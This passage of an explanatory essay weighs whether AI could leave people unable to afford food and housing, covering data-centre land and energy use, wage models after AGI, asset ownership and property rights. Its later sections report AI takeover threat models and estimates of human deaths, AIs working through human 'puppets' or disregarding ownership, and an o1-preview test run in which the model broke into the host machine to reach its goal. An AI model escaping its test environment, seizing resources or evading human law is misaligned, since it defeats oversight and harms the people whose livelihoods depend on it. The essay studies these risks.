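The network companies later found ways to connect many of the homes sooner, which suggests the shortage was partly due to how they allotted capacity. Other demand was growing too, and the network had needed investment for some time. West London is better evidence that data centres can delay housing than that they can prevent it.

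### Farmland

Data centres themselves take almost no farmland. The world has nearly 4 billion acres of cropland, and the projected 40,000 acres of new sites would take up about 0.001 per cent of it even if they were all built on cropland. American farmers use several hundred times as much land to grow maize for ethanol.

Data centres also take up little land in Virginia, which has an unusually large number of them. All the sites operating in 2024 covered an area equal to about 1.4 per cent of the farmland the state lost between 2017 and 2022. A farmer who rents a field can still lose it when the owner accepts a developer's offer. A few counties could lose a lot of farms this way, but the effect on the price of bread is too small to measure.

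Water is a possible exception in dry places, because some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of it. JLARC found that most data centres in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more. In the later version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues find that towns draw more water for the public supply as data centres grow.

Supplying data centres with power takes more land than the buildings do. Conservation experts told JLARC that solar farms were the main threat to Virginia's undeveloped and agricultural land. Like farmers, solar developers want open, fairly flat land, and data centres are the main reason Virginia's demand for power is rising. Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels therefore starts from something that already happens on a small scale.

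### Eleven or twelve doublings

The International Energy Agency put the world's data centre electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over the year. The physicist David MacKay gave a range of 5 to 20 for solar panels. At 10 watts per square metre, running every data centre on solar power would take about 5,500 square kilometres of solar farms, roughly 34 times the area of the projected new sites.

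World cropland covers about 15.7 million square kilometres, some 2,800 times the area of those panels. If the panels' area kept doubling, it would match that of all cropland between the eleventh doubling (2,048 times the starting area) and the twelfth (4,096 times).

| Doublings after 2025 | Electricity use (terawatt-hours a year) | Area of panels (square kilometres) | Compared with world cropland |
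|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 5,500 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 3,900 | 44,000 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 31,000 | 354,000 | 2% |
| 9 | 248,000 | 2.8 million | 18% |
| 11 | 993,000 | 11.3 million | 72% |
| 12 | 1,990,000 | 22.7 million | 144% |

The agency's figure for 2024 was 415 terawatt-hours, which implies growth of about 17 per cent in a year. At that rate, electricity use would double every four and a half years, and the panels would cover as much land as the world's cropland in about 50 years. Electricity use by American data centres grew more slowly, from 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023. At that rate, the panels would take about 65 years to cover the same area.

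The ethanol case suggests that food would become more expensive well before the panels covered all the land. If every panel went on cropland, the panels would cover 5 per cent of it after about seven doublings, which would take a little over 30 years at the faster pace. That is similar to ethanol's share of staple calories.

This calculation assumes that a growth rate measured over a year or a decade continues for half a century and that all the panels go on farms, so it is not a forecast. Many things could break the trend, although some would only delay it.

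If electricity use kept doubling, finding more space for solar panels would help only for a limited time. Deserts have strong sunshine and few crops, and the Sahara alone is more than half the size of all the world's cropland. But once the other suitable land was full, a desert area as large as all cropland would fill up after one more doubling. Even the oceans, which cover about 23 times as much area as cropland, would provide room for only four or five more doublings, or roughly 20 years. Where the panels go still matters greatly in the early decades, and companies have good reason to prefer cheap desert to good farmland if they can get the power to their servers.

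Nuclear power needs far less land. A plant can produce several hundred watts per square metre of its site, so nuclear power could supply the first six or seven doublings with hardly any effect on farming. If growth went on long enough, heat would become the limit, because servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Putting panels and servers in space would avoid both the land and heat problems, but almost none of the industry's computing power is in space so far.

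More efficient chips could slow the growth in electricity use, since they do the same work with less power. But data centre companies have tended to use the saved power for more computing. One of their representatives told JLARC that "a 200 MW data center is going to be a 200 MW data center". That makes sense while customers want more computing than the industry can supply. If customers ever had as much as they wanted, better chips would reduce the industry's electricity use.

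The trend could also end because customers run out of money. After six doublings, data centres would use about as much electricity as the whole world generates today. By the time their solar panels covered as much land as crops do, data centres would use about 1.4 million terawatt-hours a year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost around $69 trillion, or about 60 per cent of the world's current annual output. Unless people became many times richer, they could not spend that much on computing, and growth on this scale would require AI systems that bought computing for themselves. The second condition could therefore hold worldwide only if the first one did too.

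## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

Even if AI systems bought land and power on an enormous scale, people could still feed and house themselves as long as their pay kept up with the cost of necessities. The third condition is therefore that wages fall below that cost. The historical evidence so far is against this. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, although machines took over a great deal of work in those years.

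Matthew Barnett, in a January 2025 Epoch AI article on AGI and wages, says he thinks AGI could break this pattern. A power loom needed someone to mind it, and the weavers it replaced could look for work that looms couldn't do. AGI, by definition, could do that work too, along with any new jobs it created. Barnett therefore treats AGI as extra workers rather than better tools.

### More workers on the same land

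Whether AI counts as workers or as tools makes a large difference to wages. Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output, to which the numbers below add some illustrative values:

Y = A L^0.6 K^0.3 W^0.1

- Y is total output.
- A is the level of technology.
- L is labour, meaning people and AGIs together.
- K is capital, such as factories, railways and tools.
- W is land, which stays fixed.

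In a competitive market, the powers are also shares of income. Workers of both kinds receive 60 per cent of output, owners of capital 30 per cent and landowners 10 per cent. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

wage = 0.6 A K^0.3 W^0.1 / L^0.4

A hundredfold increase in capital would raise the wage about fourfold, because each worker would have more to work with, while a hundredfold increase in labour would cut it to 16 per cent of its original level.

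Barnett thinks something like the second case could happen soon after AGI arrives. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take enormous effort and many permits. AGIs could therefore multiply much faster than the factories, roads and machines that they need in order to be useful. If nothing else changed, a 316-fold increase in labour would cut the wage to a tenth of its earlier level.

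But AGIs could also build factories. If labour and capital both grow 100 times, the wage falls only to 63 per cent of its starting level, and the fixed supply of land is the only cause. Land has so little weight in this formula that labour and capital would have to grow ten billion times to cut the wage to a tenth. Better technology could easily make up for the smaller loss, since a 58 per cent improvement in A would cancel it.

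Barnett accepts that technology might keep wages high for many years, even after AGI is in wide use. He is pessimistic about the long run because of physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must slow at some point, and from then on more AGIs on the same land mean lower wages. Wages could keep falling until they reached the cost of running an AGI. Barnett expects this to be less than a person needs to live on, since an AGI that used as much energy as a person would still get more done, without tiring or losing concentration.

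Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These guesses cover wages but not welfare. They also reflect his views on whether laws will protect human jobs, whether customers will prefer people, and how long people will take to trust AGIs with important decisions, and he did not calculate them from the formula. He thinks physical limits are still far away, so the argument from those limits gives little support to the 2045 guess. That guess must rest mainly on the chance that AGIs multiply much faster than the rest of the economy can grow.

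### Pay that buys more goods and less housing

A wage can rise and still buy less housing. Suppose labour and capital grow 100-fold and technology improves tenfold. The wage then buys 6.3 times as many goods, but the rent on an acre of land rises 631-fold.

The gap arises because workers of both kinds still receive 60 per cent of output, but there are now 100 times as many of them to share it. Landowners still receive 10 per cent, and there is no more land than before. Rent therefore rises 100-fold relative to the wage. Technology can't close this gap, because it raises rent and wages in the same proportion.

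The effect on housing depends on how much land a home needs. Suppose land makes up 30 per cent of a home's cost, and building costs move in line with the prices of other goods. If builders use less land as it becomes more expensive, so that its share of the cost stays at 30 per cent, the home becomes 6.9 times as expensive. The wage is only 6.3 times as high, so the home is about 9 per cent less affordable.

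| What grows | Goods a wage buys | Land rent | Housing a wage buys, if builders save land | Housing a wage buys, if plots stay the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour 100 times | 0.16 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Labour and capital 100 times | 0.63 | 63 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Labour and capital 100 times, technology 10 times | 6.3 | 631 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

If technology improved twelvefold instead of tenfold, the 9 per cent loss would become a gain, with housing about 4 per cent more affordable. But either result would require each home to use only about a ninetieth of the land it used before. A house on a 450 square metre plot would be replaced by a flat in a tower, with a 5 square metre share of the ground. If people kept living in houses on plots of the old size, each house would cost 190 times as much as before, and a wage would buy only 3 per cent of the housing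 it used to.

Korinek and Stiglitz warn that rich landowners could push workers out of city centres. This could happen even if production needed no land. Wages could then buy as many goods as before, but workers would still need somewhere to live.

The formula probably understates the danger in one respect, because it keeps landowners' share of income at 10 per cent however scarce land becomes. Korinek and Stiglitz note that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, the landowners' share rises as labour and capital multiply, which leaves less for everyone else. On the other hand, the formula treats all land as equally useful for everything. Servers in a desert do not compete with homes in Manchester for land, and as long as data centres have plenty of cheap land to choose from, there is no reason for housing rents to rise 631-fold.

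### A wage set by the price of computing power

The economist Pascual Restrepo, a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, offers a more hopeful model of wages after AGI. His paper *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing. This might include producing food and energy or advancing science, and computers eventually do all of it, sometimes alongside people. Growth doesn't require more supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, so some of that may stay entirely with people.

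In the long run, someone who competes with AI earns the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 40 units of computing power, and each unit could produce 50 cents' worth of output elsewhere, then replacing the bookkeeper costs $20 an hour, and the bookkeeper earns the same amount. If the economy then doubles its computing power, output nearly doubles, but the bookkeeper still earns $20 an hour. Potters and waiters who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

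Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second, and that the economy's computers might one day do 10^54. Human pay would therefore shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, though it wouldn't have to fall in absolute terms, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers.

He also proves that wages as a whole would be at least as high as before AGI. If 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to earn. A competitive economy already puts workers where they add the most, so they must add at least that much outside the zone, and their pay reflects what they add.

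The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo says that if the economy also relies on other finite resources, the "logic breaks down", because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. For example, a farmer who wants to go back to the old ways can't do so if the rent on a field has risen 631-fold. Restrepo expects any loss to be limited, because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if wages fell, wages and land rents together would still rise, though this would mainly help people who own land.

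In both Barnett's and Restrepo's accounts, people end up earning what it costs to have a machine do their work, but the two differ on whether that cost keeps falling. In Restrepo's model, the value of an extra unit of computing power settles at a constant level, because the economy can always use more of it equally well. But if land took a tenth of income, as in the worked example, and technology stood still, a millionfold increase in computing power and other capital would cut both that value and people's pay to about a quarter of their earlier levels.

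Restrepo's result also applies to workers as a group, so some workers could still be much worse off. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a job can disappear almost as soon as someone works out how to automate it. People with a rare skill earn a premium only until AI can do all of their tasks. Their pay then drops at once to the cost of the computing power that replaces them.

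### Wages that rise before they collapse

In the years before AGI, there might be no sign that wages were about to fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks work down into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines gradually take over the tasks in that order, starting with the easiest. The tasks depend on each other, so the ones that only people can do limit how much gets produced. In a restaurant where machines cook but only people can wait at tables, faster cooking makes waiters more valuable.

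If machines then become able to do nearly everything, the displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks, and human work is no longer scarce. In one of the paper's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about four fifths of all tasks. By the time machines can do 91 per cent, wages have dropped by about 85 per cent, and a person earns no more than a unit of capital doing the same work.

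That example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital raises the value of whatever people still do. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment:

- If there is an upper limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all, and wages collapse however much people save and invest.
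- If there are always harder tasks left for people, wages can keep rising forever, but only if automation doesn't outrun investment. With the paper's figures, machines must take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

The paper also simulates several scenarios. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If AGI takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

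The model doesn't include a subsistence level, so a wage collapse in it doesn't necessarily mean that workers earn too little to live on. With the paper's starting figures, full automation cuts the wage to a little over a third of its original level, where it stays while output grows by 18 per cent a year. If prices didn't change, that wage would still cover food and housing for someone who had spent a quarter of their original pay on them, but not for someone who had spent half. The model's one typical household supplies all the labour and also owns all the capital, so it becomes much richer as its wages fall.

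Korinek and Suh find that wages end up much lower when their model includes a fixed input, such as minerals or land, that receives 10 per cent of income. Wages settle at 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.5 after full automation without the fixed input. With the fixed input, human work always stops being scarce eventually if automation keeps approaching completeness, even if machines still can't do some tasks. In the simulation where machines take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, wages peak after about ten years, and people lose their advantage over machines after 25.

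This simulation shows what scarcity can do to wages when nothing offsets it, but it is a poor guide to timing. Land and minerals were also limited during the past two centuries of automation, yet wages rose because people found ways to get more out of each acre and each tonne of ore. The simulation assumes no such progress. Korinek and Suh show separately that if AI speeds up research, wages rise along with the returns to every other input. Slower automation and jobs that society reserves for people could also help workers, though slowing automation would mean giving up a growing share of output.

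### What current jobs data can show

Early research found that AI affected hiring but had little effect on pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while pay had hardly changed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours.

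Korinek and Suh's model predicts steady wages both in a future where wages rise forever and in the years before a collapse, so steady wages are weak evidence against a later fall. The decline in jobs for young programmers is equally weak evidence that wages will fall, because employers may be cutting junior posts for other reasons, such as high interest rates or having hired too many people during the pandemic. Even if AI is the only cause, young workers may find other kinds of jobs that pay enough to live on. None of this tests Barnett's argument, which is about AI that can do every job.

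Average wages might also be a poor warning sign. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that an employer can't get useful work from someone who earns too little to eat. An employer would probably not hire someone whose work was worth less than their living costs, unless the state or somebody else fed them. Minimum wage laws would have the same effect. People whose work was worth too little would be unemployed and drop out of the wage statistics, so average pay among those still in work could even rise. The share of adults who earn enough to cover local food and housing costs would be a better measure.

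### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that AI could make human work worthless, even if it were better than people at everything. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain if each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least. The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known version of this argument, using a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist hires the secretary anyway, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

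Smith applies this to AI with invented numbers. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human at treating patients, but each hour it spends on them produces $1,000 less than an hour of engineering would. So the AI should do the engineering, and the human should see the patients.

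Smith thinks people could keep earning good wages because AI, unlike human workers, needs computing power. The supply of chips is finite at any moment, and their owners will put them to the most valuable uses, leaving other work for people. He imagines an economy so rich that people happily pay $300 for a haircut.

Comparative advantage shows that people would have useful work to do, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Suppose firms build so much computing power that all the values in Smith's example fall to a thousandth of what they were. The AI now produces $2 an hour as an engineer or $1 as a doctor, and the human doctor produces 20 cents an hour. The AI should still do the engineering and the human should still see the patients, because the ratios haven't changed. But the doctor can live on 20 cents an hour only if food and housing have also become about a thousand times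 cheaper, and scarce land could prevent that. *Why I’m worried about job loss*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, also points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

In response to the claim that computing power will become very cheap, Smith argues that the more AI there is, the richer society becomes and the more it spends, so the value of what AI could be doing instead keeps rising without limit. Restrepo's model supports only part of this. In the model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level above zero rather than continuing to rise. That limits the price of a haircut, because nobody will pay a barber $300 if a robot can do the job equally well for $5, unless they particularly want a human barber.

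Smith says only that well-paid work is possible, and he takes the fate of horses seriously. He thinks city land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses became too expensive, and that food was a smaller problem because calories were getting cheaper. His main worry for people is energy, which both people and AI need. If chip makers could turn any amount of energy into more computing power, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford fuel or food.

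He considers this unlikely, partly because he expects governments to step in, and partly because chips are hard to make for reasons that have little to do with energy. He cites Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Such costs protect wages only while they keep chips too scarce for AI to use all the available energy.

In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith adds that the real economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy, rather than every job, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much. His optimism about wages therefore depends on the second condition not being met, either because AI doesn't need much of what people need or because the law limits how much it can have.

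According to the theory of comparative advantage, trade leaves people no worse off than if they had not traded. This gives strong protection to a family with its own field, which can refuse a bad offer and keep growing its own food. In Restrepo's model, workers in the zone without AI have the same protection as long as they can get what they need to work. Tenants have much less protection, because even those who never trade with an AI have to pay housing rents that AI owners' bids have pushed up.

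## Whether owning assets would protect people

A tenant who owned enough shares in data centres could pay a higher rent out of the profits. The fourth condition is that most people could not do this, because their income from savings, shares, land and other property would not make up for their lost wages.

*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes the simplest optimistic argument, that as long as property rights hold, the worry that AGI will outcompete people amounts to saying that it will make everyone enormously rich.

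The formula that Barnett uses for wages supports the idea that owning land would protect people. In the example where labour and capital grow 100-fold and technology improves tenfold, output and land rent both rise 631-fold. A family that had collected $1,000 a year in rent from a field would then collect $631,000, even if nobody in the family could find work.

Shareholders gain less. Owners of capital still receive 30 per cent of output, but there is 100 times as much capital, so each machine earns only 6.3 times as much as before. Shares that paid $40,000 a year now pay about $252,000. A shareholder whose rent used to be $10,000 a year can afford a flat in a tower, which now costs about $69,000 a year, but not a house on its old plot, which costs $1.9 million.

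A shareholder could keep up with landowners by owning a constant share of all capital instead of a constant number of machines. But keeping that share while total capital grows 100-fold requires reinvesting much of the income, which someone without wages needs to live on.

The forum post goes further and claims that people would be better off even if AGI owned all the capital, because voluntary trade makes people richer. But in the Bengal famine of 1943, voluntary trade did not save labourers who had only their work to sell.

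### Who owns enough to live on

Ownership is much more unequal than income. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A country would have a coefficient of 0.9 if a tenth of its people owned equal amounts of shares and everyone else owned none.

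The poorest half of American households own about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2 per cent of global wealth.

About two thirds of American households own their home, though most still have a mortgage. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median net worth was about $396,000 for families who owned their home and about $10,000 for families who rented. About 58 per cent of families owned shares, often through a retirement account. Around one in ten households had no wealth or owed more than they owned.

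If necessities cost $20,000 a year and assets return 5 per cent a year, a person with no wage would need $400,000 in assets to pay for necessities from the returns alone.

If necessities become more expensive every year, the person has to reinvest part of the return so that their income rises too. They then need assets equal to the yearly cost divided by the difference between the rate of return and the rate at which the cost rises. The table assumes that the first $20,000 bill comes after a year.

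| Yearly return | Yearly rise in the cost of necessities | Holding needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | $400,000 |
| 5% | 3% | $1 million |
| 5% | 5% or more | no holding lasts forever |
| 15% | none | $133,000 |
| 15% | 10% | $400,000 |

If an AI boom paid investors 15 per cent a year but also raised the cost of necessities by 10 per cent a year, they would be no safer than with a 5 per cent return and steady prices. Once the cost of necessities rises faster than the return, even a large fortune eventually runs out. With a 5 per cent return and costs rising by 8 per cent a year, $400,000 runs out in the seventeenth year, and $800,000 lasts about 28 years.

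The median tenant family's $10,000 would earn $1,500 a year at 15 per cent, enough to support one person for about four weeks. If the family could leave the money invested at that rate for 20 years, it would grow to about $164,000, and the annual return would then support one person if necessities still cost $20,000 a year. But a family that loses its wages at the start has to spend the $10,000, which would support one person for six months.

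Owning a home outright reduces the amount a person needs. If housing makes up half of the $20,000, a homeowner needs only $200,000 invested at 5 per cent to pay for food and energy. Homeowners are also protected against rising land prices because they already own the land. But the home provides no money for groceries unless the owner lets a room or sells.

### Why people might sell their land

Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people would sell their land to AI systems, which could offer more than the land is worth to its owners. Suppose a field brings in $1,000 a year. A family that would give up $1 now only for at least $1.05 next year values that income at $20,000. A more patient buyer, who accepts a 2 per cent return, values it at $50,000. If they agree on $35,000, both consider themselves better off. A buyer who was no more patient than the family but could earn $3,000 a year from the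 field would pay up to $60,000.

Selling can raise the family's income. If it invests the $35,000 at 5 per cent, it receives $1,750 a year instead of $1,000 in rent. It loses if it spends the money, or if the rent from the field later grows much faster than the investment. Its children lose the field without having agreed to the sale. An AI might also predict the land's value in ten years far better than the family can. The law already limits what children can sell without an adult's approval, to protect them from bad bargains of this kind.

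Native Americans lost a great deal of land after 1887, when Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots. The government held the plots in trust at first, so their owners could not sell them. Owners who later received full title could sell but also owed property tax, and many lost their land by selling it or failing to pay the tax. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, though much of that loss was land the government declared "surplus" and passed to settlers.

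If the law barred people from selling land and other fixed inputs to AI systems, they could keep using what they own without paying its rising price. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation". People use energy up, so they would need a permanent right to a certain amount every year. The alternative is to pay people an income that regularly adjusts to the prices of these inputs. If more expensive land and energy raised the cost of necessities from $20,000 to $60,000, the income would also triple.

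Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about universal basic capital, a policy that gives everyone a right to a share of the income from capital. They argue that people must not be able to sell these rights or accumulate other people's, because the policy would otherwise stop reducing inequality. In Barnett's formula, a fixed share of all capital income keeps pace with rent. But if land became scarce enough for landowners to take a growing part of total income, that share would grow more slowly than rent, and an income tied to land and energy prices would protect people better.

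Congress tried something like unsellable capital in 1971, when it settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples partly by creating corporations and making Native people the shareholders. They could not sell their shares for 20 years, and Congress later changed the law so that the ban continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

Barring sales also has serious disadvantages:

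- Owners cannot raise money in an emergency. They also find it hard to borrow, because a bank does not want land as security if it cannot sell it. This is a familiar problem on American reservations, where the government still holds much of the land in trust.
- Land stays in less productive hands. Owners could let it instead, but a 99-year lease with all the money paid in advance is almost a sale, so the ban would have to cover long leases too.
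- Buyers can hide behind companies or human agents. AI systems cannot legally own land today, so a ban that named only AI would change very little.
- People who own nothing gain nothing. A ban passed today would preserve the present distribution, in which tenants have no land to keep.

The last objection is the most serious, because people without assets are the ones most at risk. The proposal in *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* would include them by treating "the future" as the common property of humanity, so that an AGI would have to pay to use up part of it, for example by filling the galaxy with probes. An income tied to the prices of land and energy would also reach people without assets, and it would leave owners free to sell their assets. But someone, probably a government, would have to keep paying that income.

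### Whether property rights would last

If property rights did hold, owners would be in a stronger position than they are now. A rich investor today can't always buy success, because talented people are scarce and many of them care about more than money. With AGI, the investor could run as many copies of a talented AI as they could pay for. People who owned a lot when AGI arrived could therefore keep their lead, and people who owned nothing would have no career to help them catch up.

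But ownership depends on enforcement. For most assets, ownership is an entry in a land register or a company's database, which has value because courts, police and officials act on it. If AI systems replaced the people who do this work, a family's claim to its field would depend on those systems continuing to follow human law. Economic models usually assume that property is secure, so they can't be used to show that it would stay secure. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their remedies rely on this assumption.

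In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues described how owners could lose control in stages. Firms might let an AI manage its own earnings because doing so raises their profits or market share. The AI might work through human "puppets", or even illegally. It might later disregard human ownership, perhaps in a conflict over scarce resources, though Growiec and colleagues give no probability for this.

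AI systems might also dispossess people legally. If they had enough influence over legislation, they could get land taxed at close to what its most profitable user would pay. A flat has room for many racks of servers, so the tax could be more than a human resident could afford, even though the same rule applied to everyone.

Some people already lose their homes over unpaid property tax. Hennepin County in Minnesota took Geraldine Tyler's flat over a debt of about $15,000 in unpaid tax, interest and penalties, sold it for $40,000 and kept the difference. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the county had no right to the surplus. The Court did not dispute that the county could sell her home to collect the tax.

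AI systems may have their own reasons to leave people's property alone. They would need stable rules to invest and trade with each other, and a rule that let the strong take from the weak could one day be used against any of them. Suppose ten equally rich AI systems own 99 per cent of everything and people own the remaining 1 per cent. If the ten divide up what people own, each becomes about 1 per cent richer. But each is worse off on average if doing so raises the chance that the others will later take everything it has by more than about one percentage point. The less people own, the smaller the risk needed to deter AI systems from taking it.

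AI systems might respect people's property to keep their own secure, but only if they believe that what happened to people could happen to them. European settlers in North America maintained firm property rights among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. Young voters could in theory strip pensioners of their savings, but they care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems don't expect to become human.

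People would probably be safer if they owned the same kinds of assets as the AI systems, such as shares in the same companies. A rule could still cancel only the human shareholders' claims, but other shareholders might reasonably worry that theirs would be next. Land that only people are allowed to own, as in the reservation Korinek and Stiglitz describe, would be easier to single out.

### A small share of a very large economy

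In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the hope that, if AI systems did seize everything, people could survive on the little that the AIs could easily spare. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light, so a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could apparently leave the planet alone and give up almost none of the sun's energy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the essay.

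Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the AI's energy by about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods businessman, is $77. Arnault does not give $77 to a stranger merely because he can afford it. He would have to want to, just as the AI would have to want to leave the gap.

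Arnault has given money to charity, but Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault chooses the causes. The AI's situation differs from Arnault's in one way that favours people. Arnault could not afford to give $77 to everyone on Earth, which would cost more than $600 billion, whereas the AI would only have to spare one Earth. But it would still need a reason to spend the energy on Earth rather than on the many other things it could do.

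People might offer the AI something in return for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to Arnault, he could buy one for less elsewhere. For the trade to work, people would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something the AI values more than what it could make with the same light.

The Arnault comparison is weaker if the law still binds the AI. Somebody who already has $77 in the bank needs Arnault only to refrain from taking it, and the courts give him a good reason to do so. People already live on Earth's sunlight, so under human law they would not have to ask the AI for it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore about an AI strong enough to ignore the law, and it adds little to the scenario in which AI firms have to buy what they want.

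Yudkowsky argues that even if one AI took only a few gigawatts, companies would go on to build others. In his example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another.

He also thinks that training AI on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into a server and steal secret text, but a fault in the test system had kept the server from starting. The model got into the machine that ran the test, started a new copy of the server and had it print the text. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but little evidence about whether an AI would want all of the sun's energy.

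Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people would keep them alive, and notes that the size of the solar system would then hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more sunlight, because crops capture little of it, but Earth receives more than enough.

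In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. If that is right, very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Christiano still thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions is closer to 50 per cent than to 1 per cent.

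*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the argument in more detail. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. The post gives about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that it would have a motive strong enough to stop its expansion from killing them.

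The post nevertheless predicts that about half of all people would die in a takeover and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 per cent, partly because killing people might help an AI to seize or keep power. These figures are guesses, and the post describes itself as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring about people even a little was no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

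An AI that cares slightly about people may also fail to act on that concern. If it valued Earth at $10, it would not pay $77 to keep it. Redwood Research suggests that an impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay, and that any AI might never get round to such a minor priority. It adds that several AIs might be in an industrial race that they could not agree to slow down, so any one of them that spared people would lose a large part of its resources.

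An industrial race is the most relevant case for the scenario in which AI firms compete for land and energy. An AI that can wait for the resources of other stars would give up only a billionth of its potential resources by leaving people what they need. Firms competing on Earth have much less to share, and crops already cover about a tenth of the planet's land. A firm that left farmland alone could fall behind rivals that built on it, even if the AI running the firm preferred to keep people fed.

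An AI that cared slightly about people might also keep them alive without preserving anything they own. Redwood Research suggests that an AI could boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people alive in a shelter. They would have food and housing for as long as the AI kept providing them.

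## Whether governments and voters would step in

A government could still provide food and housing to people with no wages and too few assets by taxing the owners of AI. The fifth condition is that governments and voters would not do this or anything else that worked. Rich countries already spend a great deal on people who can't support themselves, so they would need a reason to stop.

### States that no longer need taxpayers

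Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because states needed them. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of responsive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. States had to build schools to get skilled workers, and had reason to grant rights to people they wanted as willing recruits. In the United States, income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, mostly from people's pay. If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come from AI profits instead, and a government could neglect its citizens' health and education without becoming poorer.

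*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this argument to companies as well as states. In their view, anyone who controls AI that can do people's jobs has less reason to invest in people. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Drago and Laine want AI tools to spread widely so that people stay economically useful, and they want stronger democratic institutions.

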